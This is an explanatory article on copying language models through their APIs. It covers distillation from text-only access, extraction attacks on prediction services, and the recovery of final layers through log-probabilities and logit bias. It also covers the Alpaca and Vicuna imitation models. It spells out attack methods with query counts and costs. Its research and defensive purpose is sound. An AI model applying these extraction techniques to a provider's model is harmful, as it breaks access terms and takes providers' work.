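# Copying AI Models Through Ordinary Queries: Distillation from Text-Only Access

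## How a model can be copied from its answers

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models, usually to turn a large, expensive model into a smaller, cheaper one. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell access to their language models over the internet, and a customer who saves the replies to enough prompts can use them to train a student. Such a customer has text-only access, also called black-box access, which means they can only send prompts to the model and read its written answers.

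Distillation produces a second model that behaves more or less like the first, called the teacher, but has different weights. The copier never has access to the teacher's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Most of the debate about distillation is over how closely the copy's behavior matches the teacher's.

### What a language model computes

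A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text that are often a short word and sometimes part of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model then picks a token, normally at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Someone reading a 500-token answer therefore sees 500 tokens, each drawn from a different probability distribution, but doesn't see the probabilities.

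Programs access the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests from one piece of software to another. According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create a model response*, a request consists of a model's name, some input and a few optional settings, such as a limit on the answer's length. The API then returns the model's answer as text.

Developers build these models in stages. The first stage, usually the most expensive, produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and a checker or scoring model rewards the good attempts.

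Copying from answers mostly happens at the supervised stage of training, and the student almost never starts from scratch. It is normally a base model, or one with some instruction training, that someone else has already paid to produce. It can therefore write grammatical English and a fair amount of code before it is trained on the teacher's answers. Very low prices quoted for copying a model generally leave out the cost of the student's own pretraining.

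### Two losses

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from a target. The two main forms of distillation use different targets.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, and they took the teacher's full set of probabilities as the target. Write *q*(k | x) for the probability that the teacher gives to option k on input x, and *p*(k | x) for the student's. The classical loss is

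L = − Σₖ q(k | x) · log p(k | x)

where the sum runs over every option. For a language model that means every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. The loss is at its lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Hinton and colleagues wanted the whole distribution because the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier given a photo of a BMW may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects what the classifier has learned about how things resemble each other. The bare label "BMW" leaves out this information. Since the interesting probabilities are often close to zero, they also divided the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. A high T flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities have more influence on the loss. They trained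 the student at the same high temperature and set it back to 1 afterwards.

On a test set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In a further experiment, every picture of a 3 was removed from the smaller network's training material. It still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after a single number, its built-in bias for that class, was adjusted. The bias was tuned on the test set, so this figure is slightly optimistic. The smaller network had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

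Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, brought the idea to models that write. They were compressing translation systems, and they first did the obvious thing and applied the classical loss at each word. But a translation system's real output is a sentence, so they also wrote down a version in which the "options" are all possible sentences. Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of sentences grows exponentially with length. Their way out was crude. They let the teacher translate each source sentence, kept the best translation that a search could find, and treated that one sentence, ŷ, as though it held all of the teacher's probability. The loss shrinks to

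L = − log p(ŷ | x)

which is the negative log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's written answer. Because a model produces text one token at a time, this equals the sum of −log p over the tokens of ŷ, each conditional on the ones before it. It is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's sentence where a human translator's would have been.

Training on text can match or beat training on probabilities, even when the text captures only a small part of the teacher's distribution. In the German–English experiments, the sentence found by the simplest search held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Yet the sequence-level student did better than the word-level student on English to German, and about equally well on Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. Translation is a narrow task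 with fairly few good answers per question, so these results don't settle how much written answers convey in open-ended conversation or long reasoning.

Of the two losses, a copier with text-only access can use only the sequence-level one. The classical loss requires *q*, the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which written text does not include. The sequence-level loss requires only ŷ, the reply the copier has just received, and *p*, which comes from the copier's own student. The Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise says that the technical form of distillation "is not actually possible from API models" and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data.

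*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes sequence-level training as the de facto standard for learning from closed models, but identifies two weaknesses. The student trains only on good answers, so nothing pushes it away from its own typical mistakes. During training it also always continues text that the teacher wrote, while in use it has to continue its own, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The paper's method goes somewhat beyond imitation while still needing only text access. It collects the student's answers from before any training, then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to those. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, the method matched or beat the leading alternatives in 15 of 16 comparisons.

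### What a single query gives away

Suppose a prompt reads "Tomorrow the weather will be", and the teacher gives "sunny" a probability of 0.6, "cloudy" 0.3 and "wet" 0.1.

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these numbers, along with the text. One query then shows all three words with their values, and the copier can apply the classical loss directly. If the API returns only text, one query shows a single word, probably "sunny", and the copier can't tell from that reply whether the model gave the word a probability of 60% or 99%.

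The copier can estimate a word's probability by repeating the prompt and counting how often that word comes next. After 100 queries, the estimate of a 0.6 probability has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05, so a count between 55 and 65 would be unremarkable. The error falls only with the square root of the number of queries, so reducing it to 0.01 would take 2,400 queries for one position in one text. A word with a probability of one in a million would turn up, on average, once in a million attempts, so the copier can't practically measure the tiny probabilities that interested Hinton and colleagues. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), a paper on a different use of these probabilities, mentions repeated sampling as a fallback for closed models but notes that it loses the efficiency of reading the probabilities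 in one pass.

But a copier has little reason to reconstruct the distribution. Kim and Rush point out in a footnote that if ŷ is a random draw from the teacher, the average of −log p(ŷ | x) over many draws is exactly the full sequence-level loss. The weather example shows the same thing for a single word. If the student currently gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the classical loss is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.94. With text alone, the loss on a reply is 0.69 for 60% of replies, 1.20 for 30% and 1.61 for 10%, so the average is also about 0.94.

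Written answers move the student in the right direction on average, but with more noise at each step. Hinton and colleagues note that soft targets with high entropy carry much more information per training case than hard ones, so the student can often learn from much less data. A copier who has only text therefore needs more answers. Success then depends on the query budget, meaning the number of calls to the teacher that the copier can make and pay for, and on the choice of prompts, because the student gets no evidence about subjects the teacher was never asked about.

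Log-probabilities would close part of this gap where a provider offers them. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a model classifying a lukewarm restaurant review. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral" (about 97.9%), −4.8219 for "Positive" (0.8%) and −5.6293 for "Negative" (0.4%). A text query would almost always return "Neutral", without showing the probabilities of the other two. Even with log-probabilities, the copier gets only the top of the distribution, since both Google's feature and OpenAI's API return at most the 20 most likely tokens per position.

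Providers have been removing access to log probabilities from their stronger models. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) surveyed 14 vendors of model access and found that eight returned them. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI has since told developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, but the cheaper GPT-6 Luna can run without it, so the restriction is not total. On Google's developer forum, a user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why log probabilities had disappeared after Gemini 2.5. The reply was that the API no longer returns them for the 3.X models and that this was intended.

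### Who may distil whom

A developer shrinking its own product and a competitor breaking a contract can use the same training loss. The difference is whether they have permission, and there are three common situations.

A model's owner can distil it freely, and in 2026 nearly every large developer does. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) collects examples. Google trained the small Gemma 3 models with help from a large teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained separate specialists for its V4 model with reinforcement learning and then merged them into one student, which writes its own answers while the specialists grade every token. This method is attractive because the teacher's probabilities give the student feedback at each step, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one number for a whole attempt. According to Alibaba's Qwen3 report, it took about a tenth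 of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. An outsider who sees only the teacher's text cannot use this method, because the grading requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote.

Someone else may also distil a model if its licence allows it. This is usually an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run, so the licensee can compute the probabilities locally and use whichever loss works better.

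The third situation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules, here called unauthorised distillation. The labs and US agencies prefer "distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It counts distillation within a company or under a permissive licence as authorised, and describes adversarial distillation as often covert and often in violation of a developer's terms of use. The members have an obvious interest in where that line falls. But their terms barred customers from using outputs to build competing models well before the subject became geopolitical. According to Interconnects, the clause worried American academics and builders of open models in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded in 2024, and no provider had taken action against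 the smaller builders.

The student's weights do not show which of these situations produced them. The evidence in a dispute over unauthorised distillation therefore tends to be account records, contracts and similarities between outputs.

### Levels of access

Text is the narrowest of several kinds of access that a provider can grant:

- With text, the customer sends prompts and reads the answers.
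- With log-probabilities, the customer also gets the model's scores for the likeliest tokens at each position, from which researchers have managed to recover a few of a model's actual parameters.
- With fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples, the provider adjusts a private version of the model on its own servers, and the customer queries the result.
- With internal activations, the customer can read the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it works, and in some arrangements change them.
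- With the weights, the customer holds the model itself and can run, modify or duplicate it without asking anyone.

Researchers who study AI audits usually compress this list into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about the middle category. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, place fine-tuning near the white-box end. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues' black-box category also covers more than a paying customer gets, since it can include raw reasoning and versions of the model without refusal training. Both groups had auditors in mind, but their ordering also applies to copiers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, in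 discussing audits, that stronger access brings its holder closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, only white-box access lets anyone copy the parameters outright.

Every customer receives text answers, since they are the product, so text is the baseline for judging other kinds of access. These are optional, and providers have both added and withdrawn them. OpenAI's first release of GPT-3 through an API allowed only queries, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and fine-tuning came later. OpenAI is now phasing out fine-tuning. Its *Deprecations* page gives May 2026 for closing self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and 6 January 2027 for ending new jobs for the remaining customers. Commercial APIs do not expose activations or gradients at all, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which proposes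 a service that offers them for open-weight models.

A provider can still limit how much text a copier collects. *Structured access* (2022), written before ChatGPT existed, described "model stealing" as training a new model on the original's outputs and suggested query quotas as a check. Quotas, prices and account rules all reduce the number of queries a copier can make, but they cannot reduce it to zero for a model that is on sale. Any estimate of how much log-probabilities or fine-tuning add to the risk of copying therefore has to subtract the risk that text access already creates.

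## 2016 to 2024: extracting a model through its prediction interface

Researchers were copying models through paid interfaces years before today's chatbots existed. In 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML ran services that trained a model on a customer's data and then let the customer query it. On Google's and BigML's services, the model's owner could also charge others to query it. A typical model took a list of numbers about, say, a loan applicant and returned a label ("will repay") with a confidence score, the probability that the model assigned to the label. An outsider who wanted to copy the model had only these replies to work from.

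### Solving for the weights

The replies were often enough, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their simplest target was a logistic regression. This model multiplies each input number, or feature, by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The customer chooses the features x and reads p from the reply, so only the weights w and the constant are unknown. Solving for the total gives

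log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The left side is now a known number, and the right side is a sum of unknowns multiplied by known values, so each query yields one linear equation.

A logistic regression model with one feature has two unknowns, the weight w and the constant β, and two queries recover both. If a query with x = 0 returns 0.269, then β = log(0.269 / 0.731) = −1. If a query with x = 1 returns 0.731, then w + β = log(0.731 / 0.269) = 1, so w = 2. A model with 20 features has 20 weights and a constant, so 21 queries recover it exactly, as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others. One query with every feature set to 0, plus one query per feature with only that feature set to 1, would work.

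Across the two-class data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. At Google's prices, extraction cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data, so a customer could have the service train a model on an enormous data set and then copy it with a few hundred predictions. The team also ran the attack on Amazon's live service, using models they had trained in their own account as stand-ins for a victim's. The larger model took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes to extract.

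For a neural network, the equations are no longer linear, and no formula solves them. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted a copy by gradient descent until its probabilities matched the replies, which is in effect distillation with the classical loss. Copying a small network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases.

The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label and hide the score. In the one-feature example, the reply "will repay" then shows only that 2x − 1 is above zero, an inequality that a wide range of weights could satisfy. The attacker has to search for the boundary between labels by trial and error. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies this way that matched their targets on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

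### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separated two goals by which a copier might judge a copy. Accuracy means that the copy does the task well, and fidelity means that it gives the same answers as the original, including the errors.

The goals conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. If a spam filter wrongly lets a message through, an accurate copy blocks it, while a faithful copy also lets it through. A competitor who wants to sell a spam filter needs accuracy, but a spammer needs fidelity, because a message that gets past a faithful copy will probably get past the real filter.

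Jagielski and colleagues found that training on a model's answers improves accuracy fairly easily. Their target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, while the copier had about 130,000 public pictures. A copy trained on the human-made labels for those public pictures put the right answer among its top five guesses 83.5% of the time. Training on the target's probabilities instead raised this to 84.8%. Limiting the target to returning its five highest probabilities did not lower the copy's accuracy, which was 85.0%.

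Fidelity was harder to achieve. In a separate experiment with pictures of clothing, they repeated an extraction on the same data, changing only the random choices made during training. Agreement never exceeded 93.7%, even when they fixed every random choice they could control. On images of pure noise, it was between 59% and 66%. The training data does not fully determine what a network does, particularly on unusual inputs, so any copy made by training will differ from its original somewhere.

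Hasan (2026) reports the same pattern for chat-style models in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*. After a student was fine-tuned on its teacher's text, a judge model's advantage in telling the two apart fell from 15.8 points above chance to 8.1.

Jagielski and colleagues got past this limit for small networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units by calculating the weights directly. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the attacker moves the input in a straight line, the output changes in straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. From the change in slope at a kink, the attacker can calculate that unit's incoming weights, up to a scale factor and a sign that further queries settle. With networks of up to 50,000 parameters, the copy matched the original on all 10,000 test images.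 With 100,000 parameters, the copy took about 1.2 million queries and disagreed with the original on two images.

The method needs raw scores at very high precision, so it fails if the scores are rounded or only labels are returned. This version also works only on networks of up to two layers. In a deeper network, the attacker cannot easily tell which layer a kink comes from, and small errors in the recovered first layer grow in the next. Language models are harder still because their input consists of whole tokens, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts.

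### Language models copied by training

Work on language therefore went back to training a copy on the target's answers. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) targeted versions of the pretrained language model BERT that had been fine-tuned for four tasks. The copier also started from BERT, which anyone could download, but had none of the targets' training data.

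They generated queries in two ways. In the first, they strung together random words, with a few rules to give the queries the right form, such as putting "what" at the front of a question. In the second, they used real Wikipedia text, but the questions about it were still scrambled words. Each copy used as many queries as its target had training examples. The table gives scores on the real task. For finding answers in a passage, the score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

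| Task | Queries and estimated cost | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text | Same, with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 67,349 ($62) | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 ($388) | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 ($115) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | not tested |
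| Yes/no questions on a passage | 9,427 ($5) | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 | 66.0 |

Hiding the probabilities lowered the copy's score by less than one point on each task where Krishna and colleagues tried it. The penalty in 2016 was hundredfold, and it probably shrank because the copier now began with a model that had already learned English. To test how much that mattered, Krishna and colleagues trained a copy from scratch on the passage task. It scored 58.9 with the Wikipedia queries, against 86.1 for the copy that began as BERT. The untrained network reached 79.5 when it had the real questions and the target's answers to them, so it was large enough for the task. A copy that began as XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, scored 89.2, higher than the copy that began with the same pretrained model as the target.

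Fidelity was again much lower, with the copy's answers to new random-word queries overlapping the target's by only 50.5 F1. The copies did the task nearly as well as their targets but often disagreed with them on strange inputs.

These tasks have short, fixed answers, whereas translation produces open text. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied commercial translation services using only their written output. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a new model on the German translations. The training used the sequence-level loss described earlier, with another company's system as the teacher.

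Researchers score translations with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. On a standard set of news sentences, Google scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran scored 27.8 and its copy 27.6. For Nepali to English, where good training data is scarce, Google scored 22.1, its copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data for an English–German copy could cost as little as $10.

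They also measured fidelity by computing BLEU between each copy's output and its target's. The copies of the three services scored 65.6 to 69.0. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, but that figure comes from a different, smaller data set, so the comparison is loose. The copies were similar enough to their targets to share some mistakes. The team searched the copies for small changes to a sentence that produced a bad translation, then tried the changed sentences on the real services. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a plea for help made a commercial system translate the temperature as "22°C".

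Since translation is such a narrow task, the result says little about copying a general assistant, which researchers began to try in 2023.

### Recovering a final layer

In 2024 two groups independently returned to exact recovery and applied it to commercial language models. Both used a property of the models' last computation step.

Inside a language model, the text so far becomes a list of h numbers, the hidden state, where h is the model's width. The final layer turns these into one score per token in the vocabulary. It does so by multiplying the hidden state g by a matrix W with one row per token and h columns:

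z = W g

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Its 32,000 scores are computed from only 4,096 numbers, so they cannot vary independently.

For example, suppose a model has width 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and its final layer computes the scores as g₁, g₂ and 2g₁ + g₂. For every prompt, the third score is twice the first plus the second, so all possible outputs lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Once an observer has two outputs that are not multiples of each other, every later output is a linear combination of those two.

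The same argument holds at full size. If an observer collects n outputs as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W H, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. Q cannot have more independent columns than W, so it has at most h of them, however many queries the observer makes. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, counts them by producing a list of numbers that drops sharply after position h.

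In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this way of counting a model's dimensions on six open-weight models. For five of them, the count was within one of the nominal width. For GPT-2 Small, the method returned 757 instead of the nominal 768, because the model uses only 757 dimensions in practice.

The decomposition also recovers the final layer up to a transformation, as a matrix W G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. No number of score queries can determine G completely. A model with final layer W G and hidden states G⁻¹g would produce identical outputs, because (W G)(G⁻¹g) = W g. Most models also scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last step, which narrows the ambiguity to a rotation.

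Commercial interfaces did not return full lists of scores, but they did return log-probabilities for the top five tokens. They also offered a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's score and which developers use to block or favour certain words. Together these were enough. If a large bias B pushes token i into the top five beside the model's own favourite R, then

z_R − z_i = log p_R − log p_i + B

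where the two probabilities are the ones returned after the bias. The softmax's normalising term is the same for both tokens and cancels. Four tokens fit beside the favourite in each reply, so a model with 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the method on five of its models. They recovered the width of ada (1,024) for about $1 and its final layer for $4. For babbage, they recovered the width (2,048) for $2 and the final layer for $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all four widths but asked the team not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team did not extract the final layers of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, which they estimated would have cost $2,000 and $8,000 in queries.

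In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and saw the drop in singular values between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed a width of 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted replies can only push the count up. They then suggested that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width are about that size. This second estimate is much weaker, since width does not determine the number of layers.

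They also saw how customers could benefit. The space that a model's outputs occupy works as a signature, which changes when the provider retrains the final layer. A customer who records this signature can detect an unannounced update, or check whether a company is passing off someone else's open-weight model as its own.

The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it holds about 131 million parameters, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing it, and left open whether such attacks add to the threat from ordinary distillation. Finlayson and colleagues thought knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

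### The withdrawal of log-probabilities

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack to OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The easiest fix the researchers had suggested was to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack cost about ten times as much.

Removing log-probabilities does not fully prevent extraction. A customer who sees only text but can still set a logit bias can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token. The smallest bias that works equals the difference between that token's score and the score of the model's original choice. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Finlayson and colleagues noted that no known method recovers the full output if the provider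 removes logit bias instead of log-probabilities.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have restricted log-probabilities, which were once widely available, because of the extraction risk. Gemini 3.X does not return log-probabilities, and neither does GPT-6 for reasoning requests, which is consistent with this trend.

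Many interfaces still return a short list of probabilities, and theorists have begun to work out what such a list leaves hidden. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, consider a single position in a text where the customer sees the K highest-scoring tokens out of V. If the interface returns true probabilities, the hidden share is one minus their sum. If it returns only relative scores, the customer knows just that no hidden token scores above the lowest visible one, τ. The hidden share could then be anything up to

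U = (V − K) e^τ / (Z + (V − K) e^τ)

where Z is the sum of e^score over the visible tokens. This is the case in which every hidden token sits exactly at the limit.

On a small maths model with K = 20, the hidden share U averaged 0.91. It averaged only 0.18 with true log-probabilities, which are what OpenAI and Google return. Both figures are for single positions, so a copier might still recover more by combining evidence across many positions. Nie and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Golowich and colleagues that an algorithm can efficiently learn any model with this low-rank structure if it can query full probabilities. A comparable result for truncated lists would matter more in practice.

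Nie and colleagues also measured how much skill a student gains from each kind of access. Their teacher was a 0.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on school maths problems, which had raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. A student that started from the same base model recovered 12% of that gain from the top-K scores on the problem texts, 56% from the full scores, and 96% from the teacher's written solutions. The comparison is not quite equal, because the score-trained students saw scores only for the words of the problem and not for the solution. But it shows that a provider who truncates the scores and leaves the written answers alone protects very little of what the model can do.

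### The limit of exact recovery

For a language model, exact recovery has not gone beyond the final layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue, because the layers below are not linear. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that a better algorithm would not help, because the outputs often do not determine the weights underneath. In his toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix of the layer below could change without altering any output.

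That proportion comes from the toy model, whose inputs used only 8 of the 64 available dimensions, and Khilar leaves open a proof for realistic models. The argument also concerns only the weights. A copier does not need the original's unused weights to build a model that gives the same answers, though nobody has shown how to calculate an equivalent for a large language model.

As of June 2026, when Khilar was writing, no published work had recovered a whole frontier model through its interface. Researchers had exactly recovered only logistic regressions, decision trees, small ReLU networks and the final layers of a few language models. They had extended the ReLU attacks beyond two layers, according to Carlini and colleagues, but none of those attacks scales to a production language model. The final-layer recoveries all relied on numbers in addition to text, either scores in the reply or,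 in the more expensive variant, a logit bias in the request.

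## 2023: Alpaca and the limits of imitation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike the classifiers and translation services that researchers had copied until then, it would attempt almost any written task, so copying it seemed to require examples of almost everything. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University reported a model that behaved much like one of OpenAI's recent assistants and had cost less than $600 to make. Several similar models followed within weeks, and researchers began to ask how much these copies had learned from the original models.

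### How Alpaca was made

According to *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a university group needed a strong pretrained model and good training examples to build its own assistant. For the pretrained model, the group used LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had just released. It got the examples from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that customers could query through the API.

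The group also needed tens of thousands of varied prompts, and it had the teacher write those as well. The method came from Wang, Kordi and colleagues' *Self-Instruct* (2022) and works as a loop:

1. People write 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. These form the starting pool.
2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by people and two by the model, and asks the model to continue the list with new ones.
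3. The model writes an input, where the task needs one, and an answer. For classification tasks it picks the label first and then writes an input to fit. Otherwise the inputs lean towards one label: asked for sentences to check for grammar mistakes, the model usually wrote correct ones.
4. The program throws out instructions that overlap too much with existing ones, or that mention things like images, which a text model can't handle. The rest go into the pool, and the loop starts again.

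Wang and colleagues ran this loop on the original GPT-3 and got 52,445 instructions. One of them checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% came with a correct and acceptable answer. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on this flawed data, which it had generated itself, its score on a set of unseen language tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data.

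That experiment used no stronger teacher, so the 175 seed tasks were GPT-3's only new source of information. Before training, it usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop, but afterwards it answered the question. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better use of abilities GPT-3 already had.

Alpaca kept the loop but replaced GPT-3 with the stronger text-davinci-003. Stanford's notes on the released code describe ways the team saved money, such as requesting 20 instructions at a time and generating only one example for each. The team collected 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers for less than $500 in API fees. Taori and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on these pairs, which took three hours on eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs) and cost less than $100 at cloud prices.

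Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, and its conditions were favorable to Alpaca, since the prompts were everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, and the judges had built the model. Taori and colleagues also found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974.

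The Stanford team restricted Alpaca to academic research, in part because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. They later closed the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

### Vicuna and the quality claims

Researchers at several American universities released LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) at the end of March. They collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so they didn't need to query a teacher themselves. These conversations had two advantages over Alpaca's data: real people had written the prompts, and many had several turns. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took one day on eight GPUs and cost about $300.

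That is 192 GPU-hours. Meta had already paid for pretraining the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which LMSYS's comparison table lists at 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times as many.

LMSYS claimed that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. It gave each chatbot 80 questions and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to mark the answers out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. A footnote to the claim called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The scoring was also generous to weak models. In a separate pairing, plain LLaMA, which had no instruction training, scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. So a score of 92% does not mean that a model can do 92% of what ChatGPT can.

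In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues reused Alpaca's 52,000 instructions but had GPT-4, a much better teacher than Alpaca's, write the answers. Crowd workers compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter model with Alpaca on 252 instructions. They judged the new model more helpful 54% of the time and Alpaca more helpful 20% of the time. On honesty, most comparisons were ties, and Alpaca was slightly ahead. Peng and colleagues nonetheless concluded that learning from GPT-4's answers could give performance "very comparable" to GPT-4's own on unseen instructions, although the student still trailed the large commercial chatbots when GPT-4 graded the answers.

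In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the Vicuna team later examined its own method of using GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But when it compared two very similar answers and the researchers swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference solution, that fell to 3 of 20. It could solve some of the problems it misjudged, but the answers it was judging misled it.

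High agreement between GPT-4 and crowd workers is reassuring only if the workers are hard to fool, and neither had checked facts very closely.

### The False Promise experiments

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) tested the claims with more rigorous measurements. They trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT, separately varying the amount of imitation data, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the base model, which was either GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters or LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion.

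Their data were good by the standards of the time. They combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The prompts covered code, brainstorming, general questions and many languages.

About 70 crowd workers then compared each copy's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The result surprised Gudibande and colleagues. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

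On three automatic benchmarks, however, the copies scored no better than the base model they started from, and sometimes worse. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions of the kind people type into Google) and HumanEval (small programming problems). Adding more imitation data didn't raise these scores, and even the human ratings levelled off quickly as the data grew. A larger base model steadily raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

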